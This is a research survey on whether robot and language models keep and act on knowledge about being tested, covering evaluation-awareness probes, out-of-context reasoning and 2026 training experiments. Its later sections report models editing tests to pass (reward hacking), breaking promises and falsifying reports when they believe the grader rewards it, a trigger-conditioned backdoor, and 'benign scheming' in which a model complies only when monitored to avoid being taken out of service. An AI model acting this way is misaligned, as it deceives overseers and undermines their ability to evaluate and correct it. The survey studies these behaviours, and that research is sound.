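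Hancock and colleagues took a different approach with VLM2VLA, a policy that writes its actions as ordinary text. They argue that robot training damages a backbone so much because motor commands look nothing like the text it learned from. VLM2VLA first writes a subtask, then a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the distances to move as numbers. Because this output resembles the original training data, they could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

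The policy kept over 85% of its base model's performance on image questions. For example, its score on text in photographs fell from 68.9% to 64.9%. However, at 12 billion parameters it is larger than a small robot policy, and one round of action generation took a median of 6.1 seconds.

Hancock and colleagues also trained a version that was identical except that it wrote the digits in its actions as rarely used tokens. It did about as well on the image questions, so LoRA probably accounts for most of the preserved knowledge. But the version with ordinary text was much better at acting on that knowledge. When the arm had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, that version succeeded 60% of the time and the other 30%.

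### Restoring it afterwards

Aissi and colleagues worked with policies that had already lost most of their language ability. For each layer, they subtracted the original model's weights from the policy's, which gives the change that robot training made. They split this change into separate directions and chose how much of each to keep:

W_merged = W_VLM + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

W_VLM is the original vision-language model's weight matrix, and σₖuₖvₖᵀ is the k-th direction of change. Each αₖ lies between 0 and 1. Setting every αₖ to 0 gives the original model, and setting every αₖ to 1 gives the robot policy. Only the αₖ were trained to find good values in between, using captions from the original model and actions from the policy.

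They applied this to π0.5 and its base model PaliGemma, which has about 3 billion parameters. On a standard test of questions about images, PaliGemma scored 53.8%, π0.5 scored 8.2% and the merged model scored 48.7%. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded 88%, 90% and 96% of the time, and the merged model 89%, 88% and 93%. The method worked less well on π0-FAST, a related policy that generates its actions token by token. Merging raised its score on image questions from 9.9% to 28.9% but lowered its LIBERO success by 8 or 9 points in each group. A plain average of the weights of PaliGemma and π0-FAST completed no LIBERO tasks.

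The merged model takes the missing knowledge from PaliGemma's own weights, so we can't conclude that π0.5 still held it. Aissi and colleagues found that a policy can control an arm without most of the damage to its language. When they kept only the 16 largest directions of the weight change in each layer, the model wrote good captions but completed no tasks, as expected, since it was still nearly PaliGemma. With 1,024 directions, it succeeded on over 90% of tasks and its captions were about as good. The harm to language therefore seems to come from a small part of what robot training changes.

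Merging also makes questioning a policy about its training less reliable. A merged π0.5 might well answer a quiz about robot testing, but its answers would largely reflect what PaliGemma knew and could easily overstate how much of that knowledge remains in the policy that runs on the robot.

### Forgetting robot tasks is a different matter

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concerns the loss of robot skills, so it does not contradict these findings, despite its title. The researchers taught π0 and GR00T N1.5 ten LIBERO tasks one after another, replaying 20% of the data from each earlier task, and measured how far success on each task fell as the policy learned later ones. The average fall was 2.7 points for GR00T N1.5, while π0 got slightly better at its earlier tasks. Three smaller policies without web pretraining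 lost between 13 and 25 points.

This resistance depended on the replay. Without it, π0 lost 70 points on one group of tasks and GR00T N1.5 lost 75. A policy that kept all ten tasks could still fail to recognise a traffic sign, because its developers had trained it on robot data before the experiment began.

A few steps of further training restored skills that the policies seemed to have lost, so the policies must have kept much of what those skills required. A backbone that can no longer answer a question about LIBERO may likewise still hold some of the answer.

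### Asking a policy about its own training

None of these studies asked a VLA how developers train or test it. The nearest evidence, about road signs, documents and cartoon characters, applies only in part. VL-Think tests whether a policy can match a word to a picture, whereas knowing that developers score robots before release requires linking words to other words. Fine-tuning might damage those links more or less than it damages picture recognition. The general results do suggest that a policy with an ordinarily fine-tuned backbone would do badly on a spoken or written quiz about its training, but they don't suggest that the facts are gone. There is no reason to expect any loss with a frozen backbone.

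A fairly simple and direct test would be to train a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated subjects, then run it on pairs of statements about robot training, such as "LIBERO uses a Franka arm" and "LIBERO uses a humanoid." The probe would be run on both the original vision-language model and the policy built from it. If accuracy was high in the original but close to guessing in the policy, fine-tuning had probably removed the facts or at least scrambled them. If accuracy was high in both, the policy would still hold the facts, even if it could no longer answer questions.

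## Do larger models turn more of what they have read into behaviour?

A backbone may still hold the fact that developers score robot arms under an inspection lamp, but that fact can change how an arm moves only if the model acts on something it has only read, without an instruction or an example to copy, and recognises that the present session is a test. Researchers have measured both abilities in language models of different sizes. Larger models have mostly been better at acting on what they read. They have not been consistently better at recognising tests, and some of the best results on that ability come from models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters.

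### Seven chatbots known only from descriptions

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training that the current prompt does not mention. Berglund and colleagues tested it in 2023 by fine-tuning language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka answers everything with one fixed sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. The other three extract names, judge the sentiment of a text or deliberately answer questions wrongly. The training documents contained no example replies from these seven chatbots. At test time, the prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input, such as a question about the weather. To reply as that chatbot would, the model had to recall the description from training and follow it.

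In the first attempt, the training data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, word for word. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got at most 6% of the 700 test questions right, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the automatic marking. Five passes through the data gave worse results than one.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose to 17%. Adding 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots, whose tasks were not in the test, raised it to 37%, but worked examples without paraphrases did not help. Accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the training data.

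Allen-Zhu and Li's storage estimates do not take wording into account, but wording strongly affected whether models acted on a fact. The information that developers test robots before release appears in different words on many web pages, which resembles the varied wording that worked. A single laboratory's note about its inspection lamp, copied unchanged from site to site, is closer to the repeated wording that failed.

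The next table gives accuracy by model size for models trained on both paraphrases and worked examples. The last column averages the published scores for the six chatbots other than Quokka, whose task needs only a memorised sentence.

| Model | Parameters | All seven chatbots | Quokka | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 10% | 60% | 2% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 2% |
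| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 25% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 22% | 76% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 23% | 98% | 11% |

Accuracy rises with size in the GPT-3 family, but nearly all of the two smallest models' correct answers came from the Quokka task. Curie, which is about as large as the biggest small robot policies, gave the right calling code or antonym about 40% of the time. LLaMA-13B did slightly worse than LLaMA-7B when the Quokka task is excluded, so larger models are not always more accurate.

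The small models had learned the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues asked what each chatbot does, using prompts that had not appeared in training, even the smallest models eventually reached top scores. They had trouble acting on what they could recall. Part of the trouble was ordinary lack of skill, because smaller models also did worse when the prompt stated the task outright. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code cannot behave like Aardvark, however well it remembers the description. Similarly, a robot arm that always drops jars when it tries to be gentle would look as if it had ignored a fact about inspections.

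Combining two facts was much harder. In this version, according to some documents, a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and according to others, Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, although with one prompt format the GPT-3 models replied in German to most inputs. A robot that slows down under a lamp for strategic reasons would have to combine at least two facts, that the lamp means it is being scored and that scorers reward slow placement, and then apply them to itself.

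A fact that a small model rarely acts on can still be harmful if reinforcement learning follows, because the behaviour can appear often enough for rewards to strengthen it. In the earlier test, LLaMA-7B answered in German as Pangolin only 9% of the time. Berglund and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment and a bonus of 10 for writing in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention the bonus. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time. An otherwise similar model, trained without the Pangolin descriptions, never discovered the bonus.

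### When demonstrations point the other way

Robot policies learn mainly from demonstrations, which may conflict with a fact from web text. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) set up such a conflict in language models. They fine-tuned each model on invented profiles of teachers, in which 80% of those from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Other documents stated that nearly all teachers in one country were of the sex that was less common in the rest of its continent. The training data contained no profiles from that country. They then measured how much these statements changed the model's predictions for it.

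The statements shifted the log-odds by 0.31 in the 0.4-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, 0.18 at 1.3 billion, 0.36 at 6.7 billion and 0.52 at 175 billion. If a model would otherwise describe 20% of a country's teachers as women, these shifts would raise the share to 25%, 23%, 26% and 30%. If its output fully matched the statements, the share would be near 90%. The statements therefore affected the largest model only a little more than the smallest, although it is over 400 times larger.

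Model family mattered more than size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shifted by 1.46, nearly three times as much as the largest GPT-3 model, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model shifted by 0.99.

Some of the effect in the smallest model may come from matching words. When Meinke and Evans replaced "male" and "female" in the statements with words like "men" and "women", the smallest model's shift fell to 0.02, while the 175-billion-parameter model still shifted by 0.35. But the smallest model's shift went back up to 0.31 when the training data also included true statements about countries in the profiles, presumably because these were evidence that such statements were worth using.

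The largest GPT-3 model again shifted the most when the prompt required an extra step of inference. When the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country, the largest model shifted by 0.31, while those with up to 6.7 billion parameters shifted by about 0.1.

For a robot, this makes it less likely that training on text alone would change how it moves. If the people who recorded the demonstrations worked at the same pace with the lamp on and off, the robot would have to depart from their example because of a fact about scoring. The language models also had the advantage of being trained on statements and examples in the same round, whereas a robot's backbone is usually trained on text about testing long before it is trained on demonstrations.

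### Working out which description applies

To recognise its own test from a description, a robot would have to reason from evidence back to that description. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied this kind of inference in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned both on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies fitted one of the descriptions, and asked it what its name was and how it behaves.

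After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It also did so 49% of the time with no replies, so part of this was a general tendency to choose Pangolin. It failed to identify the other two chatbots. One of these, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels, and GPT-4o named it less often after seeing examples of its style.

Reading about Axolotl did make GPT-4o easier to train. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned it in rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model that had read the description reached 50% after four rounds, while one that had not took seven. GPT-4o mini showed no reliable sign of either effect. The researchers suspect this is because it has fewer parameters, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and two models are too few to separate size from other differences.

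### A cheap mechanism, with conditions

Out-of-context reasoning would be easier for small models if it required only a simple mechanism. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a simple mechanism is sometimes enough. In one task, they fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to always choose the safe option in various scenarios, without ever labelling it as safe. The model could then describe itself as cautious. A comparison of its activations with and without the fine-tuned weights showed that fine-tuning had added almost the same vector to them everywhere, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

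Such a list is called a steering vector because adding it pushes the model towards a concept. The words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, and on most tasks these worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

A steering vector needs only one number for each dimension of the model's activations, so even SmolVLA is easily large enough to store one. But Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector works because the model already represents the concept and has circuits that use it. Small models may lack these, in which case a steering vector wouldn't help. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model could repeat Quokka's sentence but almost never produced Raccoon's antonyms.

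Gemma also learned these tasks from examples of choices rather than descriptions, so the work doesn't show how a model comes to act on something it has read. Wang and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results don't show whether the mechanism takes fewer resources in a smaller model.

One of their tasks is closer to the case of a robot that changes its behaviour under a lamp. They trained the model to take risks only when a trigger phrase was present. Adding a steering vector whether or not the phrase appeared was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples. Early evidence suggests that the vector made the model's attention pick up the trigger. The model was poor at reporting that it had a trigger, so the task failed as a test of out-of-context reasoning. But the result does suggest that a model may need only a simple mechanism to behave differently on a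 signal once training has taught it to.

### Does recognising a test improve with size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that it follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. This means that each doubling of size multiplies a model's evaluation awareness score by the same factor.

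They built a linear probe for each layer of each model from 203 pairs of prompts, each pair contrasting a test with ordinary use:

v = (m_test − m_use) / ‖m_test − m_use‖

Here m_test and m_use are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and v is the direction from m_use to m_test. The researchers then ran the models on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a public benchmark that labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The probe scored a prompt as more test-like the further its activations pointed along v.

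They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random testing prompt above a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each model's score was the largest distance from 0.5 in any layer. This distance can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law would have to stop holding at some size. Choosing the best layer also favours larger models, since they usually have more layers and therefore more chances to score well by luck. With 200 prompts of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03.

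The evidence for a general law is weaker than the headline claim. Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models in the four families they kept, and they report neither an exponent nor a measure of the curve's fit. Five of the models are versions of Gemma 3, and the other families contribute one or two each. They excluded a fifth family, Qwen 2.5, because its signal appeared in unusual layers and earlier work had found signs that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with size. Prompt format also affected scores, since a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI scored substantially lower when they changed the template that marks conversation turns.

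Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied much the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. In the table, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. Guessing would be right half the time in the last column.

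| Model | Parameters | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
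| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.38 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.43 | 51.5% |

As Qwen models get larger, the AUROC rises, falls and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls steadily with size, and so does accuracy when the models have to answer in words. A model with 1 billion parameters has the highest AUROC, but it does no better than chance when asked and gives a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

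Manek checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. The models could not complete its questions from the opening words, and its wording was less predictable to them than that of similar questions. These checks don't rule out that the models had learned about AI testing in general from their training data. A benchmark designer would consider that contamination, but it is exactly what matters when asking what a backbone has learned from the web.

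These results contradict the claim of a predictable law across model families. Scores may still rise with size within some families, because Manek did not retest the four families behind the original curve. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and its scores don't rise steadily in either. The finding that small models can register a test is well supported. All seven of Manek's models with 7 billion parameters or fewer reached an AUROC of at least 0.69, which fits what Heidari and colleagues found in models with 7 and 8 billion. A small robot policy's backbone seems to have enough parameters to tell test-like text from ordinary requests.

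Chaudhary and colleagues also found the clearest signal in the early to middle layers, but in several of Manek's smaller models (Qwen with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion) it was clearest near the end of the network. This could matter for SmolVLA, which uses only the first half of its language model. If its backbone resembled those models, the developers would have removed the layers where the signal is clearest. But the backbone comes from a different family, and a weaker signal may also be present in earlier layers, so someone would have to probe SmolVLA to find out.

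Neither study shows that a model uses the information a probe detects, and both rely on the same written prompts rather than camera images.

### Controllers that barely respond to the camera

Small models can struggle to use camera images even for a basic task like avoiding an obstacle. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (August 2026), de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues audited four vision-language models that fit on one modest graphics processor and had no robot training. The models steered a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle by using an image and a written prompt to choose an action, such as stopping, slowing down or turning left.

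Four models on two vehicles made eight combinations to test. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model chose its most common action. Entropy measures, in bits, how varied the model's actions were, and is zero if it always did the same thing. The last column shows how much of that variation the scene's layout explains.

| Vehicle | Model | Most common action | Entropy | Explained by the scene |
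|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 0 | – |
| Drone | Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 0 | – |
| Drone | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.8% | 0.45 | 7.1% |
| Drone | SmolVLM | 48.5% | 1.82 | 8.0% |
| Ground vehicle | Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 0 | – |
| Ground vehicle | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% | 0 | – |
| Ground vehicle | Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.2% | 0.13 | 28.3% |
| Ground vehicle | SmolVLM | 64.9% | 0.94 | 3.5% |

Five of the eight combinations gave the same action at least 98% of the time. SmolVLM, which comes from the same family as SmolVLA's backbone, varied its actions much more. It chose the same action as before in 90% of frames when de Curtò and colleagues replaced the road with a plain grey rectangle, but in only 10% when they removed the image, so it evidently responded much more to the presence of an image than to what the image showed.

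Ordinary performance scores can hide this problem. A controller that always slowed down drove 514 metres on average and crashed in 3% of runs, while a scripted controller that was given the true positions of the other vehicles drove 445 metres and crashed in 38%, though the scripted controller was a weak one. The images were clear enough for a simple image-processing program to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead to within about 9 centimetres.

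These models fail at earlier steps in turning a stored fact into movement, before strategy could play a part. A controller that doesn't distinguish a clear road from a blocked one is unlikely to distinguish an inspection lamp from sunlight. If it always slows down, its oversight flip and belief sensitivity are both zero, whatever its backbone has learned about testing. A tester who finds no flip should first check that the robot responds to something simpler, such as an obstacle in its path. Otherwise, the result isn't evidence of whether the robot would act strategically if it could.

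More parameters helped in some cases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which ran on a remote server, typically stopped when the vehicle ahead was 5 metres away and slowed down when it was 27 metres away. Yet when the researchers mirrored the images, none of its 50 decisions to go left changed to right. Only two of the five models that ran remotely passed the tests for responding to distance, so being large did not guarantee that a model would pass.

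The prompt also had a strong effect. A very short prompt reduced the share of SmolVLM's most common action from 89% to 48%, while adding a few worked examples raised it to 100%. In a separate test with clearer images and fixed instructions, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion told near obstacles from distant ones with a balanced accuracy of about 86%, where guessing would give 50%. The near-constant actions are therefore partly a result of the prompting, not a fixed limit of small models.

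Fine-tuning teaches a VLA to connect images with movements, which the audited models never learned to do, so there is no reason to expect an arm controlled by a VLA to repeat one action in 98% of its decisions. The audit applies more directly to a small vision-language model that plans for a robot, choosing subtasks from images without this training.

### What else changes along with size

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in more than size. Their developers may train them on more text or use different later training, and models from different families also differ in design. Manek names all of these as possible reasons for the differences between Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Meinke and Evans found that written statements had more influence on the smaller Llama 2 model than on a GPT-3 model 25 times its size, but they also had to fine-tune the two families with different settings.

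The GPT-3 results on the invented chatbots are the cleanest of these size comparisons, because the four models come from one family and learned from the same descriptions. Small models have become much better at reasoning since then, although Li found that their factual recall has improved little for their size. A modern backbone with half a billion parameters might therefore turn more of what it has read into behaviour than GPT-3's smallest model did. The chatbot experiment also used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues tested only models that had, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a single curve that predicts behaviour from model size.

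None of these researchers measured the effect of size on a VLA. OpenVLA-OFT has about 17 times as many parameters as SmolVLA, but it also has a different backbone and generates actions differently. Robot training also differed: SmolVLA's developers froze the backbone, while OpenVLA's training removed much of what its base model could do. If the larger policy responded more to a fact about testing, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate size, a laboratory could take one family of vision-language models at several sizes and train each on the same demonstrations, with the same layers frozen. It could then teach each model the same facts about the inspection lamp, in many wordings, and measure belief sensitivity at each size.

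## What training makes a model act on what it knows about oversight?

Changing one model's training is a cleaner test of what makes a model use its knowledge than comparing models of different sizes, which usually differ in their training too. Three teams published such experiments in 2026, all on language models. Reinforcement learning made some models much more likely to act on beliefs they already held about oversight, while teaching a model only the facts usually had little effect.

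### One training run at four points

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The checkpoints are copies of the model saved at successive points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. They share the same design and pretraining but differ in how much reinforcement learning they have had.

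The team gave copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what two authorities want. This is the contrastive method that yields a strict form of belief sensitivity. The four authorities were the automated grader that scores the model in training, the people who use the model, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The team included EU law as a control because it should matter little to how a model writes code. They trained 36 copies per checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities and three points of coding style in both directions.

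Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew relative to that of each of the other three authorities between the first checkpoint and the last. The influence of those three relative to one another changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read about authorities. But the trend was uneven. In a test combining coding with moral dilemmas, Højmark and colleagues estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's influence had grown relative to that of users.

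They also tested honesty, which matters more than quotation mark style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail to complete a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. Each percentage is based on about 300 attempts.

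| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only that copy would probably have called the model honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

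### Why this measures use

The effect of the implanted beliefs on behaviour grew severalfold over the training run. A quiz would not have detected this change, because all four checkpoints were about equally accurate when Højmark and colleagues asked them directly about those beliefs.

Some of the growth came from the model recalling the beliefs more often without a prompt. In ten of the tests, the early checkpoint mentioned them in roughly 1% of its longest chains of thought and the late checkpoint in 11%. This is a change in how the model uses the beliefs, but it is separate from siding with the grader more often after recalling them.

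The team separated the two by keeping only attempts in which the model correctly recalled what an authority wanted. The grader's influence still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the other authorities. This comparison rests on few examples, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts in each of the ten tests. The grader's influence also rose among attempts with similar amounts of reasoning, so longer chains of thought don't explain the increase.

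These results come from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that if the method showed no effect in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model didn't adapt its behavior to its grader or the method had failed to instill the beliefs.

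### Rewarding a shortcut

The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what it rewards as well as how much of it a model gets. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on programming tasks and rewarded them for passing automated tests, without checking how they did it. Both learned to edit the tests, which is a form of reward hacking: earning a high score without doing the intended task.

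Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals by measuring how much the grader's supposed preference shifted one style choice in short Python programs. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model with about 120 billion parameters, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

The implanted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models apparently learned something broader than one way of cheating. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the larger shift. The result for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. In the promise-keeping test, its coding-style gaps were smaller than the original model's or even negative, but the margins of error were wide.

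### A reward that cannot tell two policies apart

A model rewarded for cheating might be expected to pay attention to its grader. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested a less obvious case, in which the reward gave no advantage to behaving differently when watched. They first trained Kimi K2.6, a newer Moonshot model, to value the total help it gives people over time, to treat rules as a means to an end, and to act on likely outcomes rather than worst cases. They also taught it to recognise when a session was monitored. None of this training included examples of a model changing its behaviour when monitored.

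They then put the model in three settings where company policy conflicted with helping the user. As a sales agent, it had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. As an assistant, it had to pass questions on certain topics to a weaker model. As a programmer, it had to skip the error checks for customers who didn't pay. In each setting, the model could open a file that recorded whether a reviewer was watching. The policy document warned that sessions might be reviewed and that a breach found in review could halt the model's deployment.

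Reinforcement learning rewarded compliance and good work only in monitored sessions, so a model that always complied and one that complied only when monitored would earn the same reward. The team stopped training once compliance in monitored sessions levelled off, as a company might, and ignored the rate of compliance in unmonitored sessions.

The table shows the oversight flip, m − u, for this model and for a control that learned only about monitoring. The trait-trained model's figures after reinforcement learning are averages over four runs.

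| Setting | Trait-trained, before | Trait-trained, after | Facts only, before | Facts only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Passing on questions | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.00 | about 0 |
| Skipping error checks | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.02 | about 0 |

The trait-trained model's reasoning changed along with its behaviour. Concern about the consequences of oversight motivated its behaviour in 2% to 26% of monitored sessions before reinforcement learning, depending on the setting, and in 92% to 100% afterwards, as judged by another language model. In a typical example from the sales setting, the model weighed one customer's wasted money against all the future customers it couldn't help if the company took it out of service.

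The model seems to have responded to what the monitoring file meant, not only to the file itself. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues gave it the same information in six other forms, including a log file, a note in plain English and a sentence in the model's instructions. In the sales and error-checking settings, it still complied in at least 88% of monitored sessions and at most 14% of unmonitored ones. When they removed the information, it broke the policy a little over half the time.

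### The model that learned only the facts

The control tests most directly whether knowing about oversight is enough to make a model act on it. It started from the same Kimi K2.6 and was trained only on the 100 example sessions about monitoring. Eighty of these formed 40 pairs, and the two sessions in each pair had different monitoring file contents but identical actions. The other 20 were documentation tasks, such as explaining what the entries in the file mean. The control could therefore learn to read the file without learning to change its actions in response. The examples were also meant to help the model use the tool that opens the file, which the original model had trouble with.

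In two of the three settings, this knowledge made almost no difference to behaviour. The control passed on restricted questions 95.8% of the time whether or not anyone was watching. In the error-check setting, it almost never skipped the checks, but it also rarely opened the monitoring file, so it usually lacked the information.

In the sales setting, however, the control pushed the expensive plan in 47.3% of monitored conversations and 12.1% of unmonitored ones before any reinforcement learning. This flip of 0.35, with a margin of error of 0.12, is more than three times the trait-trained model's at the same stage. Evidently, a model without the implanted goals can still behave quite differently under monitoring.

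Mitrani Hadida and colleagues argue that the two flips differ in kind. They had a language model sort the reasoning from monitored conversations where the tested model complied by motive. For the control, 75% was policy-following, meaning that the model complied because the policy told it to, without weighing the consequences of a breach. For the trait-trained model, 71% was what they call benign scheming, meaning that it complied to stay in service so that it could help more people. The trait-trained model also never complied when unmonitored.

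These labels don't fully explain the control's flip. If 75% of its monitored compliance was policy-following, then it followed the policy for that reason in about 35% of all monitored conversations. It complied in only 12% of unmonitored conversations, for any reason. Policy-following must therefore have been at least 23 points more common in monitored conversations, yet a model that follows a policy for its own sake should follow it whether or not it is monitored.

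The mention of a reviewer may have drawn the control's attention to the policy. The control may also have suspected that it was being tested. The original Kimi K2.6 raised that possibility in 25% of monitored sales conversations and 10% of unmonitored ones, and training on 100 examples may not have removed this tendency. The labels are also uncertain because nobody has yet checked them against human judgements.

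After reinforcement learning, the control's flip in the sales setting was 0.39, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06 in the four runs. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues have a better explanation for these figures, which is that the control was learning to push the expensive plan in every conversation, and compliance rose in monitored conversations first. In the run that gave 0.31, the flip fell to 0.09 as training continued. The trait-trained model's flip was still between 0.82 and 1.00 in all four sales runs at that point.

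The experiment suggests that facts about oversight can be enough to change behaviour somewhat, but that a lasting, deliberate difference needed something more. It doesn't isolate what that was. The trait-trained model learned from 718 example sessions and about 22 million tokens of documents, while the control learned from 100 sessions, so the amount of training may have mattered as well as its content. A control trained on the same amount of neutral text would help to separate the two.

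More reinforcement learning can also reduce a flip. In the setting where the model passed on questions, the trait-trained model's flip shrank in all four runs as it began to comply when unmonitored too. By the last check, the flip was 0.33 in one run and 0.06 or less in the other three.

### The effect does not follow size

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues repeated the sales experiment on other open models, changing the documents to name each model's real developer. The clearest result came from Qwen3.8-27B. Its flip rose from 0.03 before reinforcement learning to at least 0.96 afterwards in three of four runs. The fourth run met the stopping rule early, at 0.13, but reached 0.87 when training continued.

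Qwen3.5-397B, which is nearly 15 times larger, started with a flip of 0.31 and finished with an average of 0.25. It kept its oversight-dependent behaviour, but reinforcement learning did not amplify it. The result did not reproduce on any of NVIDIA's four Nemotron models. Two of them opened the monitoring file in only 6% to 10% of sessions, so they usually lacked the information they needed. The largest, Nemotron Ultra, mostly complied because the policy required it to, and ended with a small flip.

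Even the 27-billion-parameter model flipped for different reasons in different runs. The team examined its motives in two runs and found almost entirely benign scheming in one and about 80% policy-following in the other. The team had also tuned the training for Kimi K2.6, so other models might have responded more strongly to training designed for them. Larger models did not always show larger effects, but the team tested too few models, with too many differences between them, to conclude that size is irrelevant.

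### A belief that did not shape later training

Facts that a model reads early on may affect what it later learns from rewards. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become worse in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or helping people with harmful plans. Earlier work found that telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable in that context can prevent this broader change. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a model could learn the same idea from documents it read beforehand.

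Researchers trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended the view in debates, and judged its own hacked solutions more leniently than the original model did.

They then rewarded it for passing faulty programming tests until it hacked almost every time. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, where higher is worse. The original model, given the same rewards but no documents, scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The belief evidently did not protect the model, and the documents may have increased its misbehaviour. Telling the model directly in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable did protect it.

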